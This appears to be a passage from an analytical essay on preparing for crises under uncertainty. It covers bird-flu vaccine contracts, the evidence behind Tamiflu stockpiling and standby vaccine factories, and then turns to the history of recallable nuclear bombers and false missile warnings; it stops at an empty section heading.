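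An option of this kind avoids storing vaccine that will expire. It also makes it easier to adapt to changes in the virus, if the contract allows the manufacturer to update the strain. But the manufacturer still has to make the doses after a country orders them, and in a pandemic every government would want vaccine at once. The option is therefore worth much less than 40 million doses in storage unless the contract guarantees factory capacity and a delivery date. It also expires no later than 2028, even if the virus is still a threat then.

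Even if all 40 million doses arrived, they would cover 20 million people, about 4% of the European Union's population. For wider protection, the EU relies on contracts for vaccine made after a pandemic strain appears. A 2022 agreement with the manufacturer GSK, for example, reserved up to 85 million doses for 12 countries. Those doses would match the virus better but arrive later.

### The cancelled Moderna contract

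The United States tried to shorten the wait for a matched vaccine by funding Moderna, whose COVID-19 vaccine uses mRNA, a molecule that carries instructions for cells to make a viral protein. Manufacturers can quickly adapt an mRNA vaccine to a new strain and do not need eggs to produce it. BARDA awarded Moderna $176 million in July 2024 to develop an H5 vaccine, and about $590 million in January 2025 to speed up that work and develop vaccines against other kinds of influenza.

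On 28 May 2025 Moderna announced that the health department was ending its support for late-stage development and giving up its right to buy the vaccine. It also released results from an early trial in about 300 healthy adults. Three weeks after the second dose, 98% had antibody levels considered protective, and Moderna reported that the vaccine was generally well tolerated.

The department said that further investment was "not scientifically or ethically justifiable". It argued that mRNA technology was still under-tested and accused the previous administration of hiding safety concerns. Critics replied that people had already received billions of doses of mRNA vaccine, and that the alternatives were slower. They also worried about relying on vaccines made in eggs, because bird flu kills the hens that lay them.

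The critics have the better case on safety. Caution about a new vaccine is reasonable after the 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign, but doctors know more about the rare side effects of mRNA vaccines, including heart inflammation in some young men, than about those of almost any other new product. The government's best defence is that it already held conventional H5 vaccine for some essential workers. That stock does little for everyone else, who would have benefited most from faster production.

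A staged programme should allow a government to stop when results are poor or the threat has receded. But in this case the trial results were good and the virus was still circulating in cattle. The government stopped because it objected to the technology, and it could have raised that objection before paying for the early stages.

In December 2025 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international organisation that funds vaccine development, agreed to provide up to $54.3 million for a late-stage trial of Moderna's bird flu vaccine. In return, Moderna agreed to set aside a fifth of its production capacity for low- and middle-income countries if a pandemic occurred. Volunteers were taking part in a bird flu vaccine trial by spring 2026, according to Gavi's *Bird flu*. CEPI's contribution is about 7% of the cancelled American awards, which also covered other vaccines,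 but the money kept Moderna's in development. The United States could still try to buy the vaccine, but it no longer has a right to purchase doses and would have to negotiate for them.

### Was Tamiflu a no-regret purchase?

Antiviral drugs seemed to avoid the main weaknesses of a vaccine stockpile. Oseltamivir, which Roche sells as Tamiflu, works against many influenza strains, so a change in the virus is less likely to make it useless. The capsules last for years, and doctors already prescribed the drug for seasonal flu. When H5N1 spread across Asia and into Europe in the mid-2000s, governments bought very large quantities of it.

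Britain spent £424 million on its Tamiflu stockpile between 2006 and 2013, according to the National Audit Office's *Access to clinical trial information and the stockpiling of Tamiflu* (2013). Britain wrote off £74 million of this because health services had not kept proper records of how they stored the drug during the 2009 pandemic. The United States spent more than $1.3 billion on its antiviral reserve.

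The case for buying Tamiflu rested partly on a 2003 analysis of ten trials, most of them unpublished, which found that the drug reduced serious complications. Researchers working with Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, could not check this finding without the full trial reports. They began asking for the reports in 2009, and Roche finished releasing them in 2013.

Jefferson, Jones and colleagues published the resulting review in 2014 as *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*. In adults, Tamiflu shortened symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. The reviewers found no reduction in hospital admissions and no reliable evidence that the drug prevented serious complications. Compared with placebo, it raised the rate of nausea in adults by about 4 percentage points and the rate of vomiting by about 5. It worked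 better as a preventive, reducing the risk of symptomatic flu by about 55%.

The review weakened the case for stockpiling, but it could not show that Tamiflu would fail in a pandemic. Most people in the trials were otherwise healthy and had ordinary flu. Very few became dangerously ill, so the trials could have missed an effect on deaths.

Muthuri and colleagues (2014) looked for that effect in records of more than 29,000 patients admitted to hospital during the 2009 pandemic. Those who received Tamiflu or a similar drug had 19% lower odds of dying than untreated patients. If treatment began within two days of the first symptoms, the odds were 50% lower. The difference was larger in a registry of 308 people with H5N1, where 60% of those who took Tamiflu alone survived, compared with 24% of those with no record of antiviral treatment.

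But doctors did not assign these patients to treatment at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. For example, patients who die soon after reaching hospital have less chance to receive a drug, which makes treatment look more effective than it is. Roche also funded both projects. The registry result is too large to dismiss, but the true benefit is probably smaller.

Later research has not settled the question. In 2023 Hanula and colleagues combined 15 trials in outpatients and found no clear evidence that Tamiflu reduced hospital admissions. Plausible results ranged from roughly half as many admissions to about 30% more. A 2024 review of trials in severe influenza found that Tamiflu might shorten hospital stays by a day or two, but its effect on deaths was very uncertain. WHO's 2024 guidelines advise against Tamiflu for mild illness but suggest it for severe cases and for people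 recently exposed to dangerous animal strains. Doctors gave it to three of the American patients with H5N1 in autumn 2026. None needed hospital treatment, but their only reported symptom was eye irritation.

Buying Tamiflu for a large part of the population was not a no-regret move. Doctors could use the drug every winter, but capsules held back for a pandemic went unused in the meantime, and many expired. A smaller stock for severe cases and exposed workers is easier to defend as a low-regret purchase.

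Governments could also have learned more before buying. The main trials had finished years before the large orders, so governments didn't have to wait for a pandemic to see the results. A government spending hundreds of millions could have required the full trial reports as a condition of the sale.

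## Vaccine factories and platforms built before they are needed

A stored vaccine protects only against viruses similar to the one it targets. The bird flu vaccine in government stockpiles was no use against the coronavirus that appeared in China at the end of 2019. A government cannot stockpile a vaccine for a disease that nobody has identified yet, but it can maintain the research, factories, supplies and trained people needed to make one.

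Unlike finished doses, a vaccine factory protects nobody in the early months of an outbreak, because scientists must first design and test a vaccine for it to make. But it can be used against many different threats, and it can make ordinary vaccines until it is needed. It has no printed expiry date, so its owners may not notice when it becomes unusable.

### Platforms, prototypes and production at risk

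A vaccine platform is a method of making vaccines in which most of the process stays the same from one disease to the next. With mRNA, for example, the manufacturer changes the genetic instructions but keeps most of the equipment and the fatty particles that carry the instructions. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) assumes that a factory could switch from a failed mRNA vaccine to a successful one in two months, compared with six months for other types of vaccine.

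Even with a vaccine platform, scientists still need to know which part of a new virus to copy. The prototype-pathogen approach tries to work that out in advance. Researchers develop a vaccine against at least one virus from each of the about 25 families that infect people, and take it through early trials. If a related virus later causes an outbreak, they already have a good idea which protein to target and what dose to try.

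Production at risk means building production lines, and sometimes making doses, before trials have shown that a vaccine works. Companies normally wait for trial results because about 70% of vaccine programmes fail in trials. Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* that waiting adds at least six months to the time between approval and large-scale vaccination.

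### What earlier work saved in 2020

Before Covid-19, two related coronaviruses had caused deadly outbreaks, SARS in 2002–03 and MERS from 2012. Coronaviruses enter cells using a spike protein that changes shape in the process, and the most useful antibodies recognise its earlier shape. In 2017 a team including scientists from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) showed that two small changes would hold the MERS spike in that shape. Moderna and BioNTech, Pfizer's partner, made the same changes to the spike in their Covid-19 vaccines. Moderna had also been testing mRNA vaccines for other diseases in human trials since about 2015.

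Chinese scientists released the new virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020. The first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine on 16 March, 65 days later. Nobody knows exactly how much time the earlier research saved, but the work on the spike protein alone had taken years.

But design was only a small part of the wait. American regulators authorised the first vaccine 11 months after the sequence was published. According to Glennerster and colleagues, producing enough vaccine for 70% of the world's population took roughly two years from the detection of the virus, and most of the delay came from expanding production after approval.

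The United States tried to shorten that stage with Operation Warp Speed, which the health and defence departments launched in May 2020. The government funded production or ordered doses of six vaccines before their trials had finished. It backed three technologies in case one failed, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO. Two of them, mRNA and harmless carrier viruses, had not yet been used in a licensed vaccine. The third, purified protein with an adjuvant, had a proven record.

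The two mRNA vaccines reached the public in December 2020, and Johnson & Johnson's followed early in 2021. The other three did little for Americans. The United States never authorised AstraZeneca's vaccine, though many other countries used it, and authorised Novavax's only in July 2022. Sanofi and GSK, which had been promised up to $2.1 billion, found in December 2020 that their vaccine produced too weak a response in older people, and it never reached the American market. A government that picked one of the six at random would have had an even chance of choosing one of these three.

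### What early capacity was worth

In early 2021, Castillo and colleagues, including the economists Michael Kremer and Christopher Snyder, estimated the value of vaccine capacity. They assumed that the pandemic was causing $1 trillion of harm a month, double the International Monetary Fund's estimate of lost output, to allow for damage to health and education. In their main calculation, half the capacity starts production in January 2021 and half in April, and the benefits accumulate over 24 months.

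| Courses of vaccine the world can make per year | Global benefit | Time to vaccinate 70% of the world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $10.5 trillion | 66 months |
| 2 billion | $15.0 trillion | 34 months |
| 3 billion | $17.4 trillion | 23 months |
| 4 billion | $18.8 trillion | 18 months |
| 5 billion | $19.7 trillion | 14 months |

The baseline was 3 billion courses of annual capacity, with an average benefit of $5,800 per course of capacity. Governments were paying between $6 and $40 a course. The average overstates the value of additional capacity because the first courses go to the people at greatest risk. Adding another billion courses of capacity was worth $989 billion if production started in April 2021 and $576 billion if it started in July, so a three-month delay lost about 40% of the value.

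On these figures, production at risk can pay despite the high failure rate. Suppose a vaccine has a 30% chance of success, and building early would bring the extra billion courses forward from July to April. The expected benefit is 30% of $413 billion, or about $124 billion. Glennerster and colleagues put the cost of capacity at $1.50 to $3 per annual course when governments build it ahead of a pandemic, so with a 70% chance of failure the expected waste would be about $2 billion at most. Even if building in a rush during a pandemic cost ten times as much, the expected waste would be only $21 billion.

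The results depend most on the assumed monthly harm. Counting only lost output halves every benefit in the table, but each is still far above the price of the vaccines.

Alex Tabarrok, one of the team, wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* (2021) that governments had spent trillions on fiscal support but perhaps $20 billion on vaccines. He valued governments' advance commitments at $2.4 trillion if they had raised capacity from 2 billion to 3 billion courses. That increase is an assumption, since nobody knows how much capacity the companies would have built without the commitments.

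### Should governments build before the next pandemic?

Paying for vaccine factories is harder to justify between pandemics than it was in 2021, when one was already under way, because the factories may stand ready for decades. Glennerster and colleagues tried to work out whether they would be worth the cost.

The economists began with a record of 476 epidemics since 1600, of which 271 have data on deaths and duration. They used the full record to estimate what share of epidemics are severe, and the last 20 years to estimate how often epidemics now occur. Together these estimates imply about a 1% chance each year of a pandemic at least as intense as Covid-19. The economists valued each life at $1.3 million, a world average, and added lost output and schooling. Expected losses came to $712 billion a year, 73% of them from deaths.

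They then compared two responses to the next pandemic at least half as intense as Covid-19. In the first, governments wait until it starts and then build as much capacity as they can, before knowing which vaccines will work. In the second, they also spend $60 billion now on factories and supplies, and about $5 billion a year on upkeep. This adds enough capacity for 24 billion courses a year, with the aim of vaccinating 70% of the world within six months. The added capacity is so large partly because many production lines would be set up for vaccines that fail. The model assumes that 30% of capacity could make a successful vaccine at once and another 40% could switch to one after a delay.

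Building in advance completes the vaccination campaign about seven months sooner than waiting. Its expected benefits are $539 billion higher, and its expected costs are only $35 billion higher, because it reduces emergency spending and earns rent between pandemics. The net gain is $504 billion in present value, at a discount rate of 4% a year.

| Change to the assumptions | Net gain over waiting |
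|---|---|
| None | $504 billion |
| Pandemics are half as likely | $293 billion |
| Vaccines prevent 30% of the remaining harm, not 50% | $288 billion |
| 20% of capacity is usable at once, not 30% | $425 billion |
| The discount rate is 6% | $328 billion |
| Governments build half as much | $303 billion |
| The model allows pandemics far worse than that of 1918 | $1,255 billion |

The expected loss from pandemics is so large that building factories in advance is worthwhile even if the estimates are far off. The factories cost tens of billions of dollars, while a severe pandemic costs trillions. Glennerster and colleagues found that waiting would be better only if pandemics were 20 times rarer, or if the immediately usable share of capacity were 25 times smaller. The United States would gain $61 billion by acting alone, so it need not wait for an international agreement.

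The test of usable capacity is less reassuring than it looks because the model assumes the same usable share for factories built in advance and those built during the pandemic. The test therefore covers bad luck in choosing vaccines, but not the possibility that standby factories fail while new ones work. Standby factories had already failed in the United States.

### The factory that spoiled the vaccine

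During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the virus spread through the American population before most people could be vaccinated. From 2012 the health department spent about $400 million building or refitting three standby sites. Their contracts called for at least 50 million doses of influenza vaccine within four months of a pandemic. The company Emergent BioSolutions ran one site in Baltimore, Texas A&M University ran another, and the third left the programme in 2018.

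The department planned to keep the sites in practice with government orders and work for other companies, but it got little of either. According to GAO, the government spent about $4 million a year on average on orders before Covid-19, while officials estimated that keeping one site ready cost $30 million to $60 million a year. In 2018 an internal review found that two sites were using none of their available capacity and the third was using 7%. Drug companies did not want to move production into a factory that the government might take over in an emergency. BARDA, which ran the programme, avoided officially declaring sites ready because it would then have owed them upkeep fees it could not afford.

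*The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, describes what happened when the government called on the Baltimore plant. In April 2020 BARDA found failures in the plant's quality systems, and FDA inspectors found untrained employees and poor separation between work areas. The government still awarded Emergent a $628 million contract in May, which required the company to keep its reserved capacity ready for use. In June the executive in charge of manufacturing wrote to a colleague that "room to improve is a huge understatement". That summer Emergent reported that most of its temporary workers had little or no pharmaceutical experience.

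In October and November 2020, microbes contaminated seven batches of AstraZeneca's vaccine at Emergent's plant. In February 2021, Emergent employees removed warning labels from two containers shortly before FDA inspectors toured the building. In March, Johnson & Johnson detected a problem in a batch of its own vaccine, which turned out to contain material from the AstraZeneca vaccine made at the same plant. Production stopped in April and resumed in August, and the government ended the contract in November. Payments to Emergent totaled $330 million according to the House report and $506 million according to GAO's accounts.

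By August 2022, 525 million doses had been wasted, including 60 million that expired in quarantine, according to *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, 2022). Emergent had called an earlier figure of 400 million inaccurate (*Emergent Factory Hid Vaccine Troubles From FDA, Congressional Report Finds*, KFF Health News). The FDA released about 180 million doses, so by the committees' figures roughly a quarter of the plant's output was usable.

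Texas A&M's site avoided a disaster on that scale, but it was not ready for immediate use either. According to KEI's *Texas A&M Vaccine Manufacturing Contract Shows that cGMP Manufacturing of COVID-19 Vaccines*, the site's $265 million contract shows that a plant can be refitted for Covid-19 vaccine in about five months. Auditors found inconsistent records at Texas A&M's main subcontractor. In the sites' defence, the government had designed their emergency role around influenza vaccine, but Emergent's worst failures were in cleaning, training and waste disposal, which matter for any vaccine.

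### What idle factories do to the estimate

Glennerster and colleagues assume that renting out standby capacity between pandemics recovers 70% of its cost. The American sites had few customers, and customers might be even harder to find for a global programme, because its capacity for 24 billion courses would be in addition to what ordinary vaccination needs.

The table below recalculates the programme's value using the paper's cost formula. It compares the case where the plants work as planned with the case where they fail completely and governments build during the pandemic, as they would have done without the programme. The last column shows how likely the plants must be to work for the programme to break even.

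| Pandemic frequency | Cost recovered through rent | Net gain if plants work | Net loss if plants fail | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the paper | 70% | $504 billion | $44 billion | 8% |
| Half as high | 70% | $293 billion | $48 billion | 14% |
| As in the paper | None | $401 billion | $147 billion | 27% |
| Half as high | None | $181 billion | $161 billion | 47% |

The programme is worthwhile if the plants have regular customers, even if the plants will probably fail. Running them without regular customers more than triples the programme's cost and makes the plants less likely to work because their staff get no practice. If pandemics are half as common as the paper assumes, plants without regular customers need almost a 50% chance of working to justify their cost.

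Upkeep may also cost more than in the model. A site that can make 50 million doses in four months could make 75 million two-dose courses in a year. Upkeep of $30 million to $60 million a year would then come to 40 to 80 cents per course, compared with about 20 cents in the model. The case for building in advance is still good, but it depends much more on how governments run the factories than the original stress tests suggest.

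### Keeping a factory usable

BARDA officials told GAO that the sites needed regular production to keep experienced workers and test their equipment. Regular production also made inspections more useful, since officials found it difficult to judge an idle site. Small batches for clinical trials did not prepare the sites for commercial production.

Reserving part of a busy factory is therefore safer than maintaining an empty one. In 2023 the European Commission signed contracts with Pfizer and several European manufacturers to reserve capacity for up to 325 million doses a year. The budget was about €160 million a year, or 49 cents per dose of annual capacity. These companies already make vaccines or other medicines for sale, so they have more reason than an idle contractor to retain their workers and maintain their quality systems.

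The reserve is modest for a population of about 450 million. Giving two doses to 70% of Europeans would take 630 million doses, or nearly two years of production at the reserved rate, though other factories would presumably help. A factory already in use would also have to give up other work to make pandemic vaccines. Glennerster and colleagues note that very few plants making childhood vaccines switched to Covid-19 vaccines, and health authorities might not want them to switch in the next pandemic either.

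Castillo and colleagues recommend that governments pay for production capacity instead of a fixed number of doses, because a company paid by the dose can save money by building a small plant and delivering slowly. Emergent's contract paid for capacity, but the government spent hundreds of millions of dollars before it knew whether the plant could reliably make a usable vaccine.

In *Preparing for a Pandemic*, Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021) suggest that buyers fund capacity and bear most of the risk of failure, while keeping some direct incentives for the manufacturer. A government could, for example, hold back part of each year's fee until the plant has made a full-scale batch that passes inspection. Making the batch would cost more than leaving the plant idle, but it would reveal problems while there was still time to fix them.

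### The 100 Days Mission

The 100 Days Mission, which began under Britain's presidency of the G7 in 2021, aims to make tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days after a new pandemic threat is recognised. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) concluded in January that the target was "not yet achievable in many areas". Research funding had fallen again in the 2024 financial year. In 2025 the United States closed BARDA's Project NextGen and the NIH's centres for discovering antiviral drugs.

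The prototype-pathogen approach depends on learning how vaccines and drugs behave in people before an outbreak. Most candidates were stuck in the first phase of human trials, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission 5th Implementation Report Visual Summary* (2026). The Secretariat's mandate ends in March 2027, and it has not yet settled who will track progress afterwards.

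An outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a close relative of the best-known Ebola virus, tested the system in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2026. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) reports that CEPI issued its first vaccine contracts within two weeks. Researchers gave the first trial injections 80 days after the first reported case. That was fast by past standards, but it left only 20 days of the 100-day target for later trials and large-scale production, which had taken most of 2020 for COVID-19 vaccines.

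By 13 September the epidemic had caused more than 7,200 confirmed cases and 3,500 deaths, and there was still no licensed Bundibugyo vaccine, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling for Bundibugyo virus* (2026). CEPI was by then supporting five candidates based on different technologies (CEPI, *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials*, 2026).

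The outbreak shows a limit of relying on one prototype vaccine per virus family. The licensed vaccine against the related Zaire virus gave developers a good starting point, but they still had to begin human trials of Bundibugyo vaccines from the first phase. If someone had completed that phase before the outbreak, a larger trial could have started much sooner. Running early trials for every dangerous relative would cost more, but each trial is cheap compared with a factory.

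CEPI (2026) reports that Ethiopia, Norway and the United Kingdom pledged $240 million in September towards its plan for 2027 to 2031. Upkeep alone for Glennerster and colleagues' factory programme would cost about 20 times that amount every year.

### The American withdrawal from mRNA

On 5 August 2025, ten weeks after dropping Moderna's bird flu vaccine, the US health department announced that BARDA would wind down its work on mRNA vaccines. The department said the decision affected 22 projects worth nearly $500 million. It ended some contracts, removed mRNA work from others and rejected proposals from companies including Pfizer and Sanofi. It let a few contracts in their final stages continue, to avoid wasting what taxpayers had already spent, but said it would start no new mRNA projects.

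Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu". He wanted to move the money to vaccines he considered safer and more likely to keep working as viruses mutate, and the department gave whole-virus vaccines as an example. Healthcare Purchasing News' *HHS Announces Wind-Down of mRNA Vaccine Development Activities* (2025) reports that scientists considered the claim of ineffectiveness unsubstantiated, and cites evidence that the vaccines protect against severe disease and death from Covid-19.

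Kennedy is right that mRNA vaccines often fail to prevent mild infections, especially after a few months. But a pandemic vaccine is mainly meant to prevent deaths, which make up nearly three-quarters of the losses in Glennerster and colleagues' estimates. A vaccine that worked against many strains would be very valuable, so other technologies are worth funding too, but mRNA is still worth keeping because it can be adapted quickly to a new virus.

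In their model, Glennerster and colleagues assume a 50% chance that both mRNA and other technologies would produce a successful vaccine against the next pandemic virus, a 15% chance that only mRNA would, and a 15% chance that only the others would. By this rough estimate, giving up mRNA would cut the chance of having any vaccine from 80% to 65%. It would also remove the technology they expect to switch fastest from a failed vaccine to a successful one.

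Other governments and private companies can continue the work, so the United States has not closed off the option for everyone. But the Secretariat found that the US government was the dominant funder of vaccine platforms, and replacing its money will take time.

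## Nuclear bombers that could be recalled

In the late 1950s, American air commanders expected to have hours at most to respond to a Soviet surprise attack, whereas governments preparing vaccines measure delay in months. Such an attack could destroy the bombers of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the main American nuclear force, before they left the ground. Radar might give some warning, but its operators often saw shapes they could not identify. A commander could lose the bombers by waiting for certainty, but would start a nuclear war by ordering an attack on a false alarm.

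On 1 March 1958, General Thomas White instructed SAC to launch its alert bombers automatically in a defence emergency. In the U.S. Air Force's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, written that year, he told the other service chiefs that crews would turn back at a set point on their route unless they received a "go" word. White believed that this could be done "without the slightest risk should the alert prove to be false". If he was right, the launch was almost perfectly reversible, and undoing it would cost little more than the fuel.

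### Turning back by default

Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* describes how Strategic Air Command responded when radar showed something unidentifiable. Its commander or a deputy chose a war plan and sent it to some or all of about 70 bases. Crews took off towards their targets without knowing whether the alert was a test. If they reached the turn-back point without a coded order to continue, they had to go home. If the order came, they had to check it with their base and wait for a second order confirming it. Normally only the president could give the final order, and commanders could still recall the aircraft afterwards.

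The important choice was what a crew should do if it received no radio message. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) compared this procedure with its alternatives. Albert Wohlstetter was a strategist at RAND, a research organisation that advised the Air Force. The table applies his reasoning to an imaginary force of 300 bombers in which 5% of crews miss the message, the failure rate in the Air Force's early tests.

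| Instruction to crews | If the alarm is false | If the attack is real |
|---|---|---|
| Turn back unless ordered to continue | All 300 return | 285 continue and 15 turn back |
| Continue unless recalled | 285 return and 15 fly on to attack | All 300 continue |
| Stay on the ground until the attack is certain | None take off | The attack may destroy most of them |

Turning back by default keeps a few bombers out of a real retaliation but prevents a radio failure from starting a war. Even with better radios, telling crews to continue unless recalled would not have been safe. If each crew had only a one-in-1,000 chance of missing a recall, independently of the others, there would be a 26% chance that at least one of the 300 bombers would fly on after a false alarm. The chance of this happening at least once in ten false alarms would be 95%.

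The procedure also gave commanders time to find out whether an attack was real. A bomber flying at 500 miles an hour needs eight hours to cover 4,000 miles, and SAC expected to know long before its aircraft reached the turn-back point.

But the option lasted only until the bombers ran low on fuel and had to land. They then needed refuelling and rested crews, so a false alarm could leave the force less ready for a real attack soon afterwards. The procedure also depended on some warning. Wohlstetter expected alert bombers on the ground to offer less protection as the Soviet Union became able to attack with almost no notice, for example with missiles fired from submarines.

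### Why missiles could not do the same

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and nobody can recall it. Wohlstetter noted that any method of recalling or diverting a missile might fail. A self-destruct device that failed once after a false alarm could start a war, and an enemy who learned the self-destruct signal could use it to stop a real retaliation.

He concluded that leaders would need much clearer evidence to fire missiles than to launch bombers, so they would take longer to decide and be less likely to fire at all. White, who expected the new early-warning radars to produce false signals, likewise wrote that the Air Force would certainly not want to launch missiles on such evidence. Commanders could launch the bombers while they waited for better information.

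### The Soviet protest

On 18 April 1958 the Soviet Union asked the UN Security Council to stop American bombers from flying towards its borders with nuclear weapons. A United Press report had suggested that SAC's bombers often set off for Russia *en masse* because of false radar signals. According to Wohlstetter, the report was inaccurate and bombers had made such flights only in planned exercises. *Time*, by contrast, mentioned take-offs on real alerts, but reported that no bomber had reached its turn-back point because of an unidentified radar signal.

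The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, was mistaken when he argued that American generals might fail to call the planes back in time, because the crews would turn back without being called. *Soviet Propaganda on the Nature of the Nuclear War Threat* (1958), a study by the American government's Foreign Broadcast Information Service, includes his better argument that if Soviet bombers responded to false alarms in the same way, the two fleets might meet over the Arctic, and each side would conclude that the other was attacking.

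The protest failed on 2 May, when nine of the UN Security Council's 11 members voted against the Soviet resolution and Sweden abstained, according to the record of the Council's *Eight Hundred and Seventeenth Meeting* (1958). Earlier in the meeting, the Soviet Union had vetoed an American proposal for an Arctic inspection zone, which the other ten members supported. The American ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge, said the complaint looked like an attempt to keep American bombers on the ground as "sitting ducks for a surprise attack".

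There is some evidence that the protest was mainly propaganda. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service counted 249 Soviet broadcasts about the flights in the two weeks after the protest began, but only 15 of them were aimed at listeners in the Soviet Union. The campaign faded quickly in May. Yet Wohlstetter, who strongly supported nuclear deterrence, thought it would be "a great mistake" to dismiss the charges as just part of a war of nerves.

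President Eisenhower had worried about a similar misunderstanding. His military advisers had urged him to retaliate if Soviet planes seemed to be moving towards the United States, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on American reconnaissance flights. He thought Soviet leaders might think the same way and mistake an American overflight for the start of a nuclear war. A large formation of bombers would have been even harder to explain.

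Soviet officers also had reasons to doubt that the bombers would turn back. *Time* reports that during the Suez crisis of 1956 the United States put alert crews in the air so that they would appear on Soviet radar, so a take-off could be a threat as well as a precaution. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019), a research group in Washington, show that the first integrated American war plan, approved in 1960, included an option to strike first if the United States learned that a Soviet attack was coming. Until the bombers turned around, a precautionary launch would have looked much the same on Soviet radar as a first strike.

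American officials had described the turn-back procedure in public by November 1957. This did not solve the problem, because it also advertised that armed bombers might fly towards the Soviet Union on an uncertain warning. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Eisenhower and Herter* records the president's "real distress" that releases approved by the Pentagon had led to the protest.

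Inspection would not have removed the ambiguity either. Lodge presented the Arctic zone as a direct answer to Soviet fears, and it might have helped each side check what was in the air. But Wohlstetter, criticising Eisenhower's broader plan for aerial inspection, pointed out that no photograph can show where a flight will end up.

### Accidents on airborne alert

Launching bombers on a warning differs from airborne alert, which keeps some nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times. Airborne alert protects those bombers even if an attack comes without warning, but it risks a crash every day.

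Evidence given to Congress showed that SAC's average bomber flew 31 hours a month, or about 4% of the time. Wohlstetter used it to correct the belief, common in 1958, that a third of the bombers were always in the air. Keeping a third aloft would have been extremely expensive, and he warned that any large increase in armed patrols would raise the risk of accidents and worry America's allies. From 1961 SAC kept about a dozen B-52 bombers in the air around the clock.

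On 17 January 1966 one of the B-52s collided with a tanker aircraft while refuelling above Palomares, in southern Spain. Seven airmen died and four hydrogen bombs fell. The conventional explosives in two of the bombs went off on impact, scattering plutonium over farmland, and the US Navy took about 80 days to recover another from the sea. On 21 January 1968 a fire forced the seven men aboard another B-52 to abandon it near the American air base at Thule, in Greenland, and one of them died. The aircraft hit the sea ice and the explosives in its four bombs detonated, again spreading plutonium. Neither accident caused a nuclear explosion.

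The Soviet government's *Memorandum from the Government of the USSR* (1968) asked what guaranteed that the next crash would not set off a bomb. It cited Western press reports of a January 1961 accident in which only the last of several safety switches had prevented an explosion. The Soviet government had an interest in making the flights look reckless, but its concern was justified. An engineer at Sandia, the American laboratory responsible for the safety mechanisms, reviewed the accident, which happened over North Carolina, and also concluded that a single switch had prevented a disaster. His 1969 review became public decades later.

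An accidental explosion could have looked like an attack. Khrushchev had raised that possibility in May 1958, after a B-47 accidentally dropped a bomb on South Carolina. Such an accident was especially dangerous at Thule, which had one of the radars that watched for Soviet missiles. The B-52 was there to watch the base in case the warning system failed. The political scientist Scott Sagan pointed out that a nuclear explosion would have cut off contact with both the radar and the bomber at once, much as a Soviet first strike would have. The bomber could therefore have caused a false warning.

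SAC stopped flying nuclear weapons on airborne alert within days of the Thule crash. By then the flights were less necessary, because the United States had more than 1,000 land-based missiles and 41 missile submarines. In their memorandum, the Soviets called the flights militarily pointless in the missile age, and the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had tried to end them in 1966.

The crashes are stronger evidence against airborne alert than against launching on a warning, which would have put armed bombers in the air only occasionally. But launching the whole alert force would have sent up many more at once, in a hurry. Accidents also happened outside airborne alert. Wohlstetter mentions two from 1958, before the round-the-clock patrols began: the one in South Carolina and one involving a B-47 at Sidi Slimane, in Morocco.

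### What commanders did in 1979 and 1980

SAC still kept bombers ready on the ground. Two official inquiries examined how it responded when American computers gave false warnings of Soviet missile attacks. Senators Barry Goldwater and Gary Hart reported to the Senate Armed Services Committee in October 1980, and Congress's audit agency published its findings in 1981.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) and other command centres showed a large Soviet attack because data from a test scenario had entered the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off to look for attackers, missile crews went on higher alert, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of missiles. They ended the alert within minutes, and no nuclear bombers took off.

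On 3 June 1980 a faulty computer chip put false numbers into messages from NORAD. Screens at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two incoming missiles, then 220. SAC ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start their engines, and a command plane in the Pacific took off. But command centres had conflicting numbers and the sensors showed no missiles, so commanders stood the crews down. The fault recurred three days later and crews started their engines again, but the bombers stayed on the ground both times.

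Goldwater and Hart concluded that the electronics had failed but that the people using them had judged the evidence correctly and prevented any irrevocable response. Commanders could have launched the bombers and still recalled them, but they only had the engines started. This would have saved time if the attack had been real, while keeping nuclear weapons out of the air and leaving nothing for Soviet radar to detect. Take-off still required another decision, so the response was staged as well as reversible.

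Keeping the bombers on the ground was risky, since missiles from nearby submarines could have reached some bases within minutes. It was still reasonable, because the conflicting screens already pointed to a fault. The frequency of alarms was another reason not to launch. Goldwater and Hart counted 147 occasions in 18 months, or about 98 a year, when officers had to confer about a possible threat. If commanders had launched bombers each time, and each launch had carried a one-in-10,000 chance of starting a war, the annual risk of war from these launches would have been about 1%.

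Even these limited responses worried the Soviet Union. After the November error, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Jimmy Carter that he was alarmed such a mistake could happen.

### Did recallable bombers reduce the pressure to fire missiles?

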